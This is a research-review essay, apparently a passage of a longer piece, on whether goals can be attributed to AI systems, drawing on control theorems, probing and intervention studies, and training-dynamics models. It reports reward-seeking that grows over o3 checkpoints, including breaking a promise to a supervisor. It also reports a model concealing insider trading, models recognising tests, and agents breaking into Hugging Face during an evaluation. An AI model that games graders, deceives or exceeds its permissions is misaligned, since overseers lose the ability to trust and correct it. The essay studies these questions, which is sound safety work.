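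So behaviour constrains the goal by ruling out the other 960 sets, including the one that requires exactly 20 degrees, but the observer has to choose among the remaining 64. Virgo and colleagues write that they don't expect the good set to be a physical property of the system. It may be part of a designer's specification for a robot, or represent a biologist's hypothesis about an animal's evolution. The observer also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins. Apart from a minor convention about timing, the definition of regulation treats the two alike, so one could equally say that the room regulates the thermostat.

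Virgo and colleagues mention that defining the good set as the states in which the system still exists would reduce the observer's role. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a similar view, contrasting a machine's externally assigned goal with the most primitive goal of a self-maintaining organisation, which is to remain viable. This gives a reason for choosing one good set for a bacterium, but it helps less with a neural network whose weights persist whatever it does.

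The beliefs are not unique either. The belief map is a simplified form of the *interpretation map* from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). The interpretation map assigns each state of a machine a probability distribution over something hidden, and these distributions must change according to Bayes' theorem as inputs arrive. One of the paper's examples is a machine that stores only how many more observations it has received of one kind than of another.

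Suppose the machine observes coin flips. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two coins is in use, one that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time. If the coins are equally likely at first and heads are ahead by two, the observer would attribute to the machine 69% confidence in the first coin. But the machine's dynamics fit coins that land heads 90% and 10% of the time just as well, and under that interpretation the same internal state means 99% confidence.

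### The intentional stance as mathematics

To predict a chess computer's next move, it usually helps to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version that uses only a system's policy, not its internal states.

One way to attribute a goal to a system is to pair its policy with an imagined environment that also produces a success signal, which the system can't see. If no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once, it is consistent to describe the system as believing that it is in this environment and trying to succeed there. Every policy fits some such description, because all policies do equally well in an environment where success is impossible.

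Every policy that never randomises meets even the stricter condition of being the only optimal policy for some goal. Take any such policy, and imagine an environment that sends random sensor values and gives the system a 50% chance of success at each step until it first departs from the policy, after which success is impossible. A system that never departs is certain to succeed eventually, whereas one that departs at the fourth step has had only three chances and succeeds with probability 0.875. The policy is therefore uniquely optimal. A policy that randomises can't be uniquely optimal, because its success rate is an average over policies that don't randomise, and at least one of those succeeds at least as often.

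McGregor, timorl and Virgo give the formal proof in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). The proof leads them to question whether behaviour could, even in principle, distinguish agents from everything else. They also admit that attributing to a system the goal of acting exactly as it does will rarely explain anything, and that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another.

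Another of their results shows that the beliefs attributed to a system depend closely on the goals attributed to it. Suppose a system succeeds on its first step 90% of the time and goes to a place where pressing button A would bring a second success. Otherwise it fails and goes to a place where pressing button B would bring its first success. It can't tell the two places apart. If its goal is to succeed at least once, the best policy is always to press B, because the choice of button matters only if the first step failed. Someone who inferred the system's beliefs from the button alone might conclude that it believes it is in the second place, although it is in the first place 90% of the time.

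### A reward for whatever happens

The same trick works with rewards, as with the machine that only ever presses its left-hand button. Suppose instead that the left-hand button turns a lamp on and a right-hand button turns it off. The machine presses left when the lamp is off and right when it is on, so the lamp blinks. If each of those presses earns a reward of 1 and any other press earns 0, this is the only optimal policy.

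Attributing a reward to the machine is informative only if something limits what the reward can depend on. If it can depend only on whether the lamp is lit, the best policy is to keep the lamp lit or to keep it dark, or all policies tie. Blinking is never the only best policy, so the claim that the machine maximises such a reward has some content. But the restriction would give the wrong answer about a lighthouse, which is supposed to blink.

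Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss a general version of this limitation. A reward that depends only on the latest experience can't express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and the acceptable policies are the two that press the same button in both rooms. A policy's total reward is the sum of the contributions from each room. Together, the two acceptable policies receive the same contributions as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher totals than the unacceptable ones, even if the reward depends on the button as well as the room.

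Coherence arguments instead try to infer goals from the fact that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. For example, an agent might pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and another to swap the cherry for a banana. After three trades it has the same banana and three fewer pennies. This looks like a mistake if the outcomes are fruit and money, but if an outcome is a whole history, the agent may prefer histories with a lot of trading, and Shah's objection applies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also argues that an agent can avoid such losses without having the complete preferences that expected utility theory requires, for instance by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

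A reviewer told Shah that an agent immune to such losses is somewhat goal-directed. That is reasonable as long as money counts as an outcome and trading for its own sake does not. We may have good reasons to expect powerful systems to care about money, energy or computing time, but those reasons have to come from facts about the systems and their training.

### The case that goals are in the eye of the beholder

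Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue, in part, that measures of behaviour don't separate having a goal from being able to reach it. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally useless, so a mouse searching for cheese scores the same as one wandering. They concede that researchers may be able to fix this by first measuring what the system can do.

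They put more weight on the problem of granularity. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer can always add another condition to the description. This shows that goals are imprecise, but not that they exist only in the observer's description. If the mouse ignores cream cheese and runs to cheddar, its behavior rules out "any cheese" as the goal, whatever an observer thinks.

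Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They argue that different weights can implement the same goal, so a goal produces no distinctive pattern in the weights. But sorting points into two groups is a very limited example of a goal, and the classifiers had only the raw weights, so the result provides little evidence about whether a running network has an internal state that directs its actions.

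Their last objection is harder to answer. A mouse could learn to look for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. Cheese is then the goal partly because of the mouse's surroundings, and no examination of its brain alone would reveal this. So an internal state may direct a system without determining, by itself, which description of the outcome is correct.

### Patterns that predict

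Dennett thought that beliefs and desires attributed through the intentional stance can be real. He argued in 1991 that a pattern is real if it allows a more economical description than listing every detail. "It goes to the cheese" may predict a mouse's next hundred turns in a few words. A reward function that simply rewards whatever the mouse does has to contain the whole list of turns, so it saves nothing. Virgo and colleagues take a similar view of their own theorem. The observer chooses the interpretation, but the patterns that make it possible are in the system.

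MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a score for how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts its behaviour. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right, and the cheese is equally often on each side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the hypothesis improves on random guessing by 1 bit per choice. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction that allows for mistakes improves on guessing by 0.28 bits per choice. If it goes there half the time, the improvement is zero.

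The score requires a list of candidate goals, and if that list includes rewards for whatever the mouse does, every mouse that never randomises gets the maximum score. To guard against this, an observer can choose the goal hypothesis after watching the mouse in 50 mazes and then score that hypothesis in 50 new ones. Unlike a list of past turns, the hypothesis about cheese will apply to the new mazes. Once the observers agree on the candidates, which one predicts better is a matter of fact.

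An observer can predict behaviour well without knowing what produces it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Researchers can test language models in the same way by changing the situation described in the prompt, although Smith and colleagues think that in the worst case there may be no definite answer about what a current model believes or intends.

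Scoring an agent against a single assigned target can also hide its other tendencies. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues found that an agent assigned to reach a square on a grid was sometimes drawn towards a key that opened nothing. They recommend examining the network's activations as well as testing its behaviour.

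I think Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the goal belongs to the observer's description when it is an assigned target, which an observer or designer sets by definition, or the good set in Virgo and colleagues' theorem. An observer also chooses the words that describe a behavioural tendency, but whether a prediction based on it comes true doesn't depend on the observer. A represented goal depends on the observer least, because an experimenter can change the internal state and check whether the system's actions change as expected.

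### What a represented goal has to do

Goals combine with knowledge, which Abel and Ho call perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. A standard experiment on animals relies on this. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. A rat that stops going to the old place after very little further training was probably acting on a goal, while one that keeps going there was probably following a habit.

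*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria from philosophical work on intention for an internal state of a language model.

- Pre-commitment: the state is present before the action begins.
- Plasticity: the same state can produce different actions in different circumstances.
- Persistence: the state lasts while the system carries out the action, and guides it.

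They looked for such a state in a model that was writing programs from a list of steps, and found one that specified the next step before the model began to write it. When they copied this state into the model while it was writing a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step in that language. This is good evidence of plasticity, because the model had to write different words for the same step.

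Persistence is less straightforward, because the model doesn't seem to hold on to one state while it writes. It keeps rereading the instructions, comparing them with what it has written so far, and working out what remains to be done. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that this counts as a goal on accounts that let a system retrieve its goal whenever it needs it, but not on accounts that require the system to maintain a single state. The more permissive account seems reasonable, because people who consult a shopping list in every aisle still have the goal of buying what is on it.

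The example raises the question of where the goal is stored. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, proposes tests to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. In the programming experiments, the network represents the goal, but much of the information about it is stored in the prompt, which someone else wrote. When the researchers made the relevant parts of the network read a different list, the model switched to a step from that list.

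### Whose objective it is

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), Shkolnikov argues that even good evidence of a goal-directed mechanism doesn't show that the objective is the system's own. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. A language model may likewise take its objective from the prompt or reproduce a strategy from its training data.

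One of Shkolnikov's experiments resembles moving the rat's water. Two language models played a trading system that had used inside information, with or without a prompt objective of maximising returns. Under one set of questions, adding the objective raised the first model's preference for concealing the information by 12 percentage points when concealment protected the profits. If the model had been pursuing profit, the objective should have lowered that preference when concealment cost money, but it raised it by 3 points. The second model's increases were 9 and 4 points. This is weak evidence, because the comparison was exploratory and checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below the required standard. It still shows how an objective written in the prompt can change behaviour without the behaviour serving that objective.

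Shkolnikov applies the argument to the AI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. The prompt supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept calling the models until they met an external stopping condition. Shkolnikov considers the break-in strong evidence of what the models can do and how hard they are to control, but not evidence that they have malicious goals of their own.

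This standard excludes any objective that came from outside the system. No trained network could meet it, because a network's training and inputs, together with some randomness, determine everything it does, and it is not obvious that people could meet it either. It seems better to ask how firmly the system holds the objective. An experimenter can keep the network fixed, vary the prompt, and see whether the same internal state keeps steering it towards the same outcome, even against instructions. An objective that survived this test would still have come from training, much as a person's fear of heights comes from evolution, but it would not depend on what the prompt said.

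## Evidence from trained systems and what the theorems predict

Researchers mainly use two tools, probes and interventions, to find out what a network's activations stand for. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict some fact, such as where a wall is, from the activations. If it works on examples it has not seen, the activations carry information about that fact. In an intervention, researchers alter the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. The argument from performance to goals requires that the network use an internal model. Interventions are better evidence of this, because a probe can succeed even when the network ignores the information.

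### Beliefs about a hidden source

Suppose a source endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and someone starts reading at an unknown point. After "01", the random digit must come next. After "10", the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the reader saw "01", and has a three in four chance of being 1 if the reader saw "10". A reader who kept the posterior over the source's position would retain this difference, which would be lost by remembering only the odds for the next digit.

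Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from sources of this kind. One source has three hidden states, so each posterior is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The posteriors that a reader can reach form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale. The researchers recorded 64 activations at each position and fitted a projection onto a plane to match the correct posteriors as closely as possible. The projection reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the texts, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training,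 and *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same for other sources.

Another source produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the posteriors (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not differences in the next-bit odds (R² = 0.31). So the network kept information about the longer future, although training scored only its next-bit predictions.

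Wentworth's theorem, which shows that a memory of minimal size matches the posterior, comes closest to predicting this. But transformers don't have to keep their memory minimal, so the theorem doesn't imply the result. The way transformers compute may explain it instead. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes attention, the operation that brings information forward from earlier positions, as moving information around the triangle of possible beliefs to build the posterior.

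Those networks were tiny and had learned nothing else. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models without further training. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden sources, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes then recovered the posteriors with R² values that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Behaviour alone would not have revealed this, because the main model they examined typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that remembers only the last four or so letters.

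For two of the four families of sources, the activations gave the posterior more accurately than the true next-letter odds did, so the probes were picking up more than the forecast. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the relevant part of the activations at the last ten positions with the part for a different posterior. The model's output moved to the odds implied by the inserted posterior, while inserting an arbitrary one did not have this effect. It is still unknown whether the inserted posterior changes predictions beyond the next letter, which is what distinguishes a posterior from a forecast. The researchers also selected sources that the models predict well.

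This is good evidence for the second premise of the regulator argument if "model" means a posterior. It doesn't support the third premise, because these networks had no outcome to bring about and no actions except predictions.

### Plans in a network built without a model

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards. "Model-free" means the network's designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its actions.

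For each square, the researchers used simple probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which side the agent would next enter it. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board. The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network first represented a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

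They then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as a move along that route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Route altered | Success, by layer | Random alteration of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
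| The path of a box | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

So the network uses these predictions to decide what to do, instead of looking up its moves in a table. Its predictions still cover less than a full world model would. The probes found the predicted consequences of the plan under consideration, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns the probability of every transition under every action.

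The agent also finished the levels after the researchers had forced it onto a worse route, as one would expect of a system with a goal. But the researchers altered the route, so they did not find an internal state that specifies "all boxes on targets". The board marks the targets, and the goal may be built into how the network extends routes backwards from them.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

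To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already tracked these quantities should have needed few examples to combine them, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers fitted formulas to its outputs on five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

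They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The moves these networks ranked highest were legal at least about 90% of the time. But when the researchers trained one to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

If a correct model means the laws that generate the data, these results refute the claim that good performance requires one. Kepler also predicted orbits well by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. A predictor needs only the information from the past that helps predict the future. For example, a planet's own mass appears in the formula for the force but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so tracking it would have done little to improve the network's predictions. This does not explain why some of the formulas leave out distance, which the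 network could have computed from the positions.

The test is also limited because it measures how the network learns a new task, and a little extra training may fail to draw on information that the activations already contain. Other researchers have used probes to find the board state in Othello networks. Vafa and colleagues reply that probes can find several different candidate states in the same activations without showing which one the network uses. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a network can carry a lot of information about a state and still not rely on it when learning something else.

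The orbit predictor had no goals and chose no actions, so it is not a counterexample to Richens and colleagues' theorem. But it is evidence against extending the theorem's conclusion to every accurate predictor.

### A language model's map and its moves

Arghal and colleagues evaluated the language model GPT-OSS-20B using both tests of behaviour and probes for beliefs and plans. They gave the model a grid written as text and asked it to move one square at a time to a goal square. It chose a best move 97% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79% on grids 15 squares wide.

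A probe with one hidden layer identified the contents of about 70% of the squares from the model's activations. On grids where this probe reached 76%, a linear probe reached 39%. The decoded maps put the agent and the goal roughly in the right places but were unreliable about walls. On average, 58% of the model's moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was pursuing the goal with wrong beliefs about where things were.

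This figure should be compared with chance, though. If a wrong map has a single best move, and that move is a mistake on the real grid, a mistake picked at random will match it one time in three. The figure was 37% in the densest mazes, which is hardly better. It was as high as 88% in more open grids, but several moves there are often equally good, which makes a chance match more likely.

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next moves. It got the first move right 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned in writing, and 42% from activations recorded before. At best, it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for uniform guessing. Real paths tend to continue in the same direction, so a fair baseline would be higher than 0.1%.

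The causal evidence is much weaker than for the Sokoban agent. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they did this at every layer at once. They leave open whether the decoded maps cause the moves. The prompt specified the goal square, so even a clear causal link would have shown only how the model represents someone else's instruction.

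*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with interventions. The researchers gave two larger models a false statement, for instance that the capital of France is New York, and then asked them questions. They measured how easily each candidate answer could be decoded while the model reasoned, and the answer that was easier to decode predicted the final one. Strengthening the representation of a chosen answer changed the outcome in 67% to 85% of cases. The researchers call these representations beliefs, but their definition requires only that a concept emerges in response to the input, so a model about to repeat a user's false claim out of obedience would count as believing it.

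### Siding with the grader

When a network is trained by reward, an automatic grader often scores its outputs. The network might learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. Both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its developers' by changing what it believes those preferences are. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader favours one coding style and the developers favour another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If the copies then differ in style, the direction of the difference shows whose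 preferences the model follows. As in the experiment in which someone moves a rat's water, a change in belief reveals what the behaviour was for.

The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the developers. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

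They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from early to late training, whether the rival was users, developers or European law. Preferences among those three rivals changed much less. This comparison helps rule out the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, which would have widened every gap.

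In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks and the developers want honesty, and 9% of the time when the grader rewards honesty and the developers want finished tasks. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The researchers generally measure such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because percentages leave little room to move near 0 or 100. The gap in log-odds is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.

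The 87% was close to the rate before the model read any of the documents. So most of the late checkpoint's gap came from the other condition, in which it kept its promises once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This honesty is worrying because it may last only as long as the belief.

Højmark and colleagues did not look for the internal state behind the behaviour, and their measure does not distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. But they cite tests by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which steering against an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These results come closer to showing a represented goal than anything in the o3 experiments.

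The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training by reward, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in several ways, so this does not undermine the result for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all training by reward has this effect.

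### What each theorem predicts

Experiments can show whether trained systems meet a theorem's conditions, and whether its conclusion still holds for systems that only nearly meet them, but they can't refute the theorem itself.

| Result | What it predicts for a trained system | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A perfectly optimal regulator without needless randomness takes one action in each state | None of these networks is known to be optimal |
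| Touchette and Lloyd | If a system removes k bits more entropy than any blind policy could, its actions share at least k bits with the state | No study here measured a blind baseline |
| Internal model principle | A recurrent network that senses only the error and exactly cancels many constant disturbances settles into a different state for each | Untested here, since every network received much more than an error |
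| Wentworth | A minimal memory that serves varied decisions matches the posterior | Shai and colleagues and Balcells and colleagues found posteriors, but in networks without minimal memory |
| Richens and colleagues, long goals | An experimenter can recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices | Confirmed for agents that were built to learn a model |
| Richens and colleagues, immediate goals | Nothing guarantees that the choices determine those probabilities | Compatible with any finding, because an agent may have a model that it does not need |

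The prediction about long goals is the most informative, but nobody has run its main test. Someone would have to train a model-free agent similar to the Sokoban player, but on many goals, and query it at increasing depths. If the recovered probabilities became more accurate with depth, researchers could then look for them in the agent's activations and alter them.

Unlike the theorems, the posterior results show what is represented inside real networks whose training nobody designed to meet a theorem's conditions. The results are narrower than the theorems, though, because all the sources had a few hidden states and a known structure. Nobody can write down the correct posterior for an ordinary conversation, so we can't check whether a language model tracks it.

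### Forecasts from free energy

The free energy principle is not in the table because it makes no definite prediction about a network until someone chooses the variables and the model. Leventov made such choices in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, an essay written when ChatGPT was new, and arrived at several forecasts.

One prediction was that networks would develop a feature for surprise, an internal signal that a prompt differs from the training data, and would respond to such prompts more randomly. Researchers could test this, but a positive result would not favour the free energy principle, because ordinary training to predict text already pushes a network to spread its probabilities when the next word is hard to predict.

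Leventov also proposed looking for curiosity. If a chatbot asked for clarification of an ambiguous prompt even though nobody in its training data had done so, this would strongly support active inference. Leventov conceded that the evidence would be weaker if the behaviour appeared only after training on human feedback. Developers now routinely train chatbots on such feedback, so a clarifying question from one of them is weak evidence for active inference.

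According to the essay, language models in use would plan only within a chat, because they have no sense of time between separate requests. The plans that Arghal and colleagues decoded are compatible with this, since the model was working through a single task. Leventov was also very sceptical that chat models would learn to tell training from deployment unless developers marked the difference. That scepticism now looks misplaced for the systems people use, since Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognise when they are being tested and reason about what the grader wants. However, recognising a test is not quite the same as recognising training, and those models had been through a lot of training by reward, whereas Leventov had mainly pure text predictors in mind.

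Leventov equates having a goal with believing "I'm an agent that pursues goal X", and so predicts that a network's goals will show up as connections between its representation of itself and its representations of outcomes. The Sokoban network is a difficult case for this view. It kept forming plans for the boxes in levels from which Bush and colleagues had removed the agent, so those plans did not depend on there being a self to carry them out. A language model may well describe itself as having certain goals, but researchers who looked only at that description could miss others.

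### From optimal systems to training runs

Most of the theorems describe systems that are optimal or close to it, but a network can behave differently earlier in training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it always headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. An optimality theorem applies to that phase, but a developer who stopped training early would get an agent that goes to the corner.

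What a system learns also depends on where its training starts. In the earlier example of two buttons, the expected change in θ per round is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of pressing the rewarded button. This is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand, so a rarely used strategy initially gains about 250 times more slowly even though it earns the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this pattern as the rich getting richer. Two networks with the same training objective could therefore end up with different strategies because they were initially likely to use different ones.

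A theory of training would describe which tendencies become more common and why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait is any property that some of a model's attempts have and others lack, such as reasoning about the grader.

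The basic idea is easiest to see in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection and which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to training by reward. Let z be 1 for an attempt that has the trait and 0 for one that does not. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor w and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The share of attempts with the trait changes by

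Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w, and the covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get larger factors.

For example, suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. An update multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by 1.2, leaves the failures unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the average factor is 1.16 for attempts with the trait, 1.10 for the others and 1.106 overall. The covariance between the trait and the factor is 0.1 × 1.16 − 0.1 × 1.106 = 0.0054. Dividing this by 1.106 gives a rise of about half a percentage point, from 10% to 10.5%. If the success rates stayed the same on new tasks, the share would pass 50% after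 42 updates.

This calculation does not require the trait to cause success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this with a small artificial policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when it correlated negatively. It could not spread if no available action displayed it.

In a real network, all tasks share the same parameters, so success on one task can strengthen a strategy on others, which is why the variety of tasks matters. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

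A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can use either a trick that works in one environment or a general strategy that works in all of them, and the general strategy starts out 1,000 times less likely than the trick. Each update in the trick's environment multiplies the trick's weight by 1.1, while each update in any environment multiplies the general strategy's weight by 1.05. The model gets 200 updates, divided equally among the environments.

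| Environments | Updates in each | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | almost 0% |
| 5 | 40 | 28% |
| 10 | 20 | 72% |
| 20 | 10 | 87% |

The general strategy receives all 200 updates however many environments there are, while each trick receives fewer as the number of environments grows. If the general strategy started out 10,000 times less likely, it would need about 35 environments instead of 7 to become the more common one. *Physics of RL* finds the same trade-off in a different toy model, where enough variety made reward-seeking dominant however unlikely it was at the start.

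This approach bears on goals more directly than the theorems do. Anyone using a regulator theorem has to supply the goal, whereas here the training objective is known and the question is which tendencies it produces. The mathematics also applies to systems that make mistakes. But an observer still chooses which traits to measure, and a trait that spreads may be a habit. Someone would have to check separately whether a represented goal causes it.

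Variety alone also doesn't favour seeking reward over doing what the developers intended, because both are general strategies. They spread equally fast if the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, but even a small flaw in the grader can give seeking reward a large lead over a long training run. If the grader is wrong in 5% of tasks, doing what the developers intended might succeed 95% of the time while seeking reward always succeeds. With the same factor of 1.2 for success, the average factors are then 1.19 for the intended behaviour and 1.20 for seeking reward. If the two strategies start out equally common, seeking reward accounts for 84% of attempts after 200 updates.

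The o3 checkpoints fit this account, but they differ in how much training they had, so they don't isolate the effect of task variety. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same amount of computing, some on few kinds of task and others on many, then apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to each copy.
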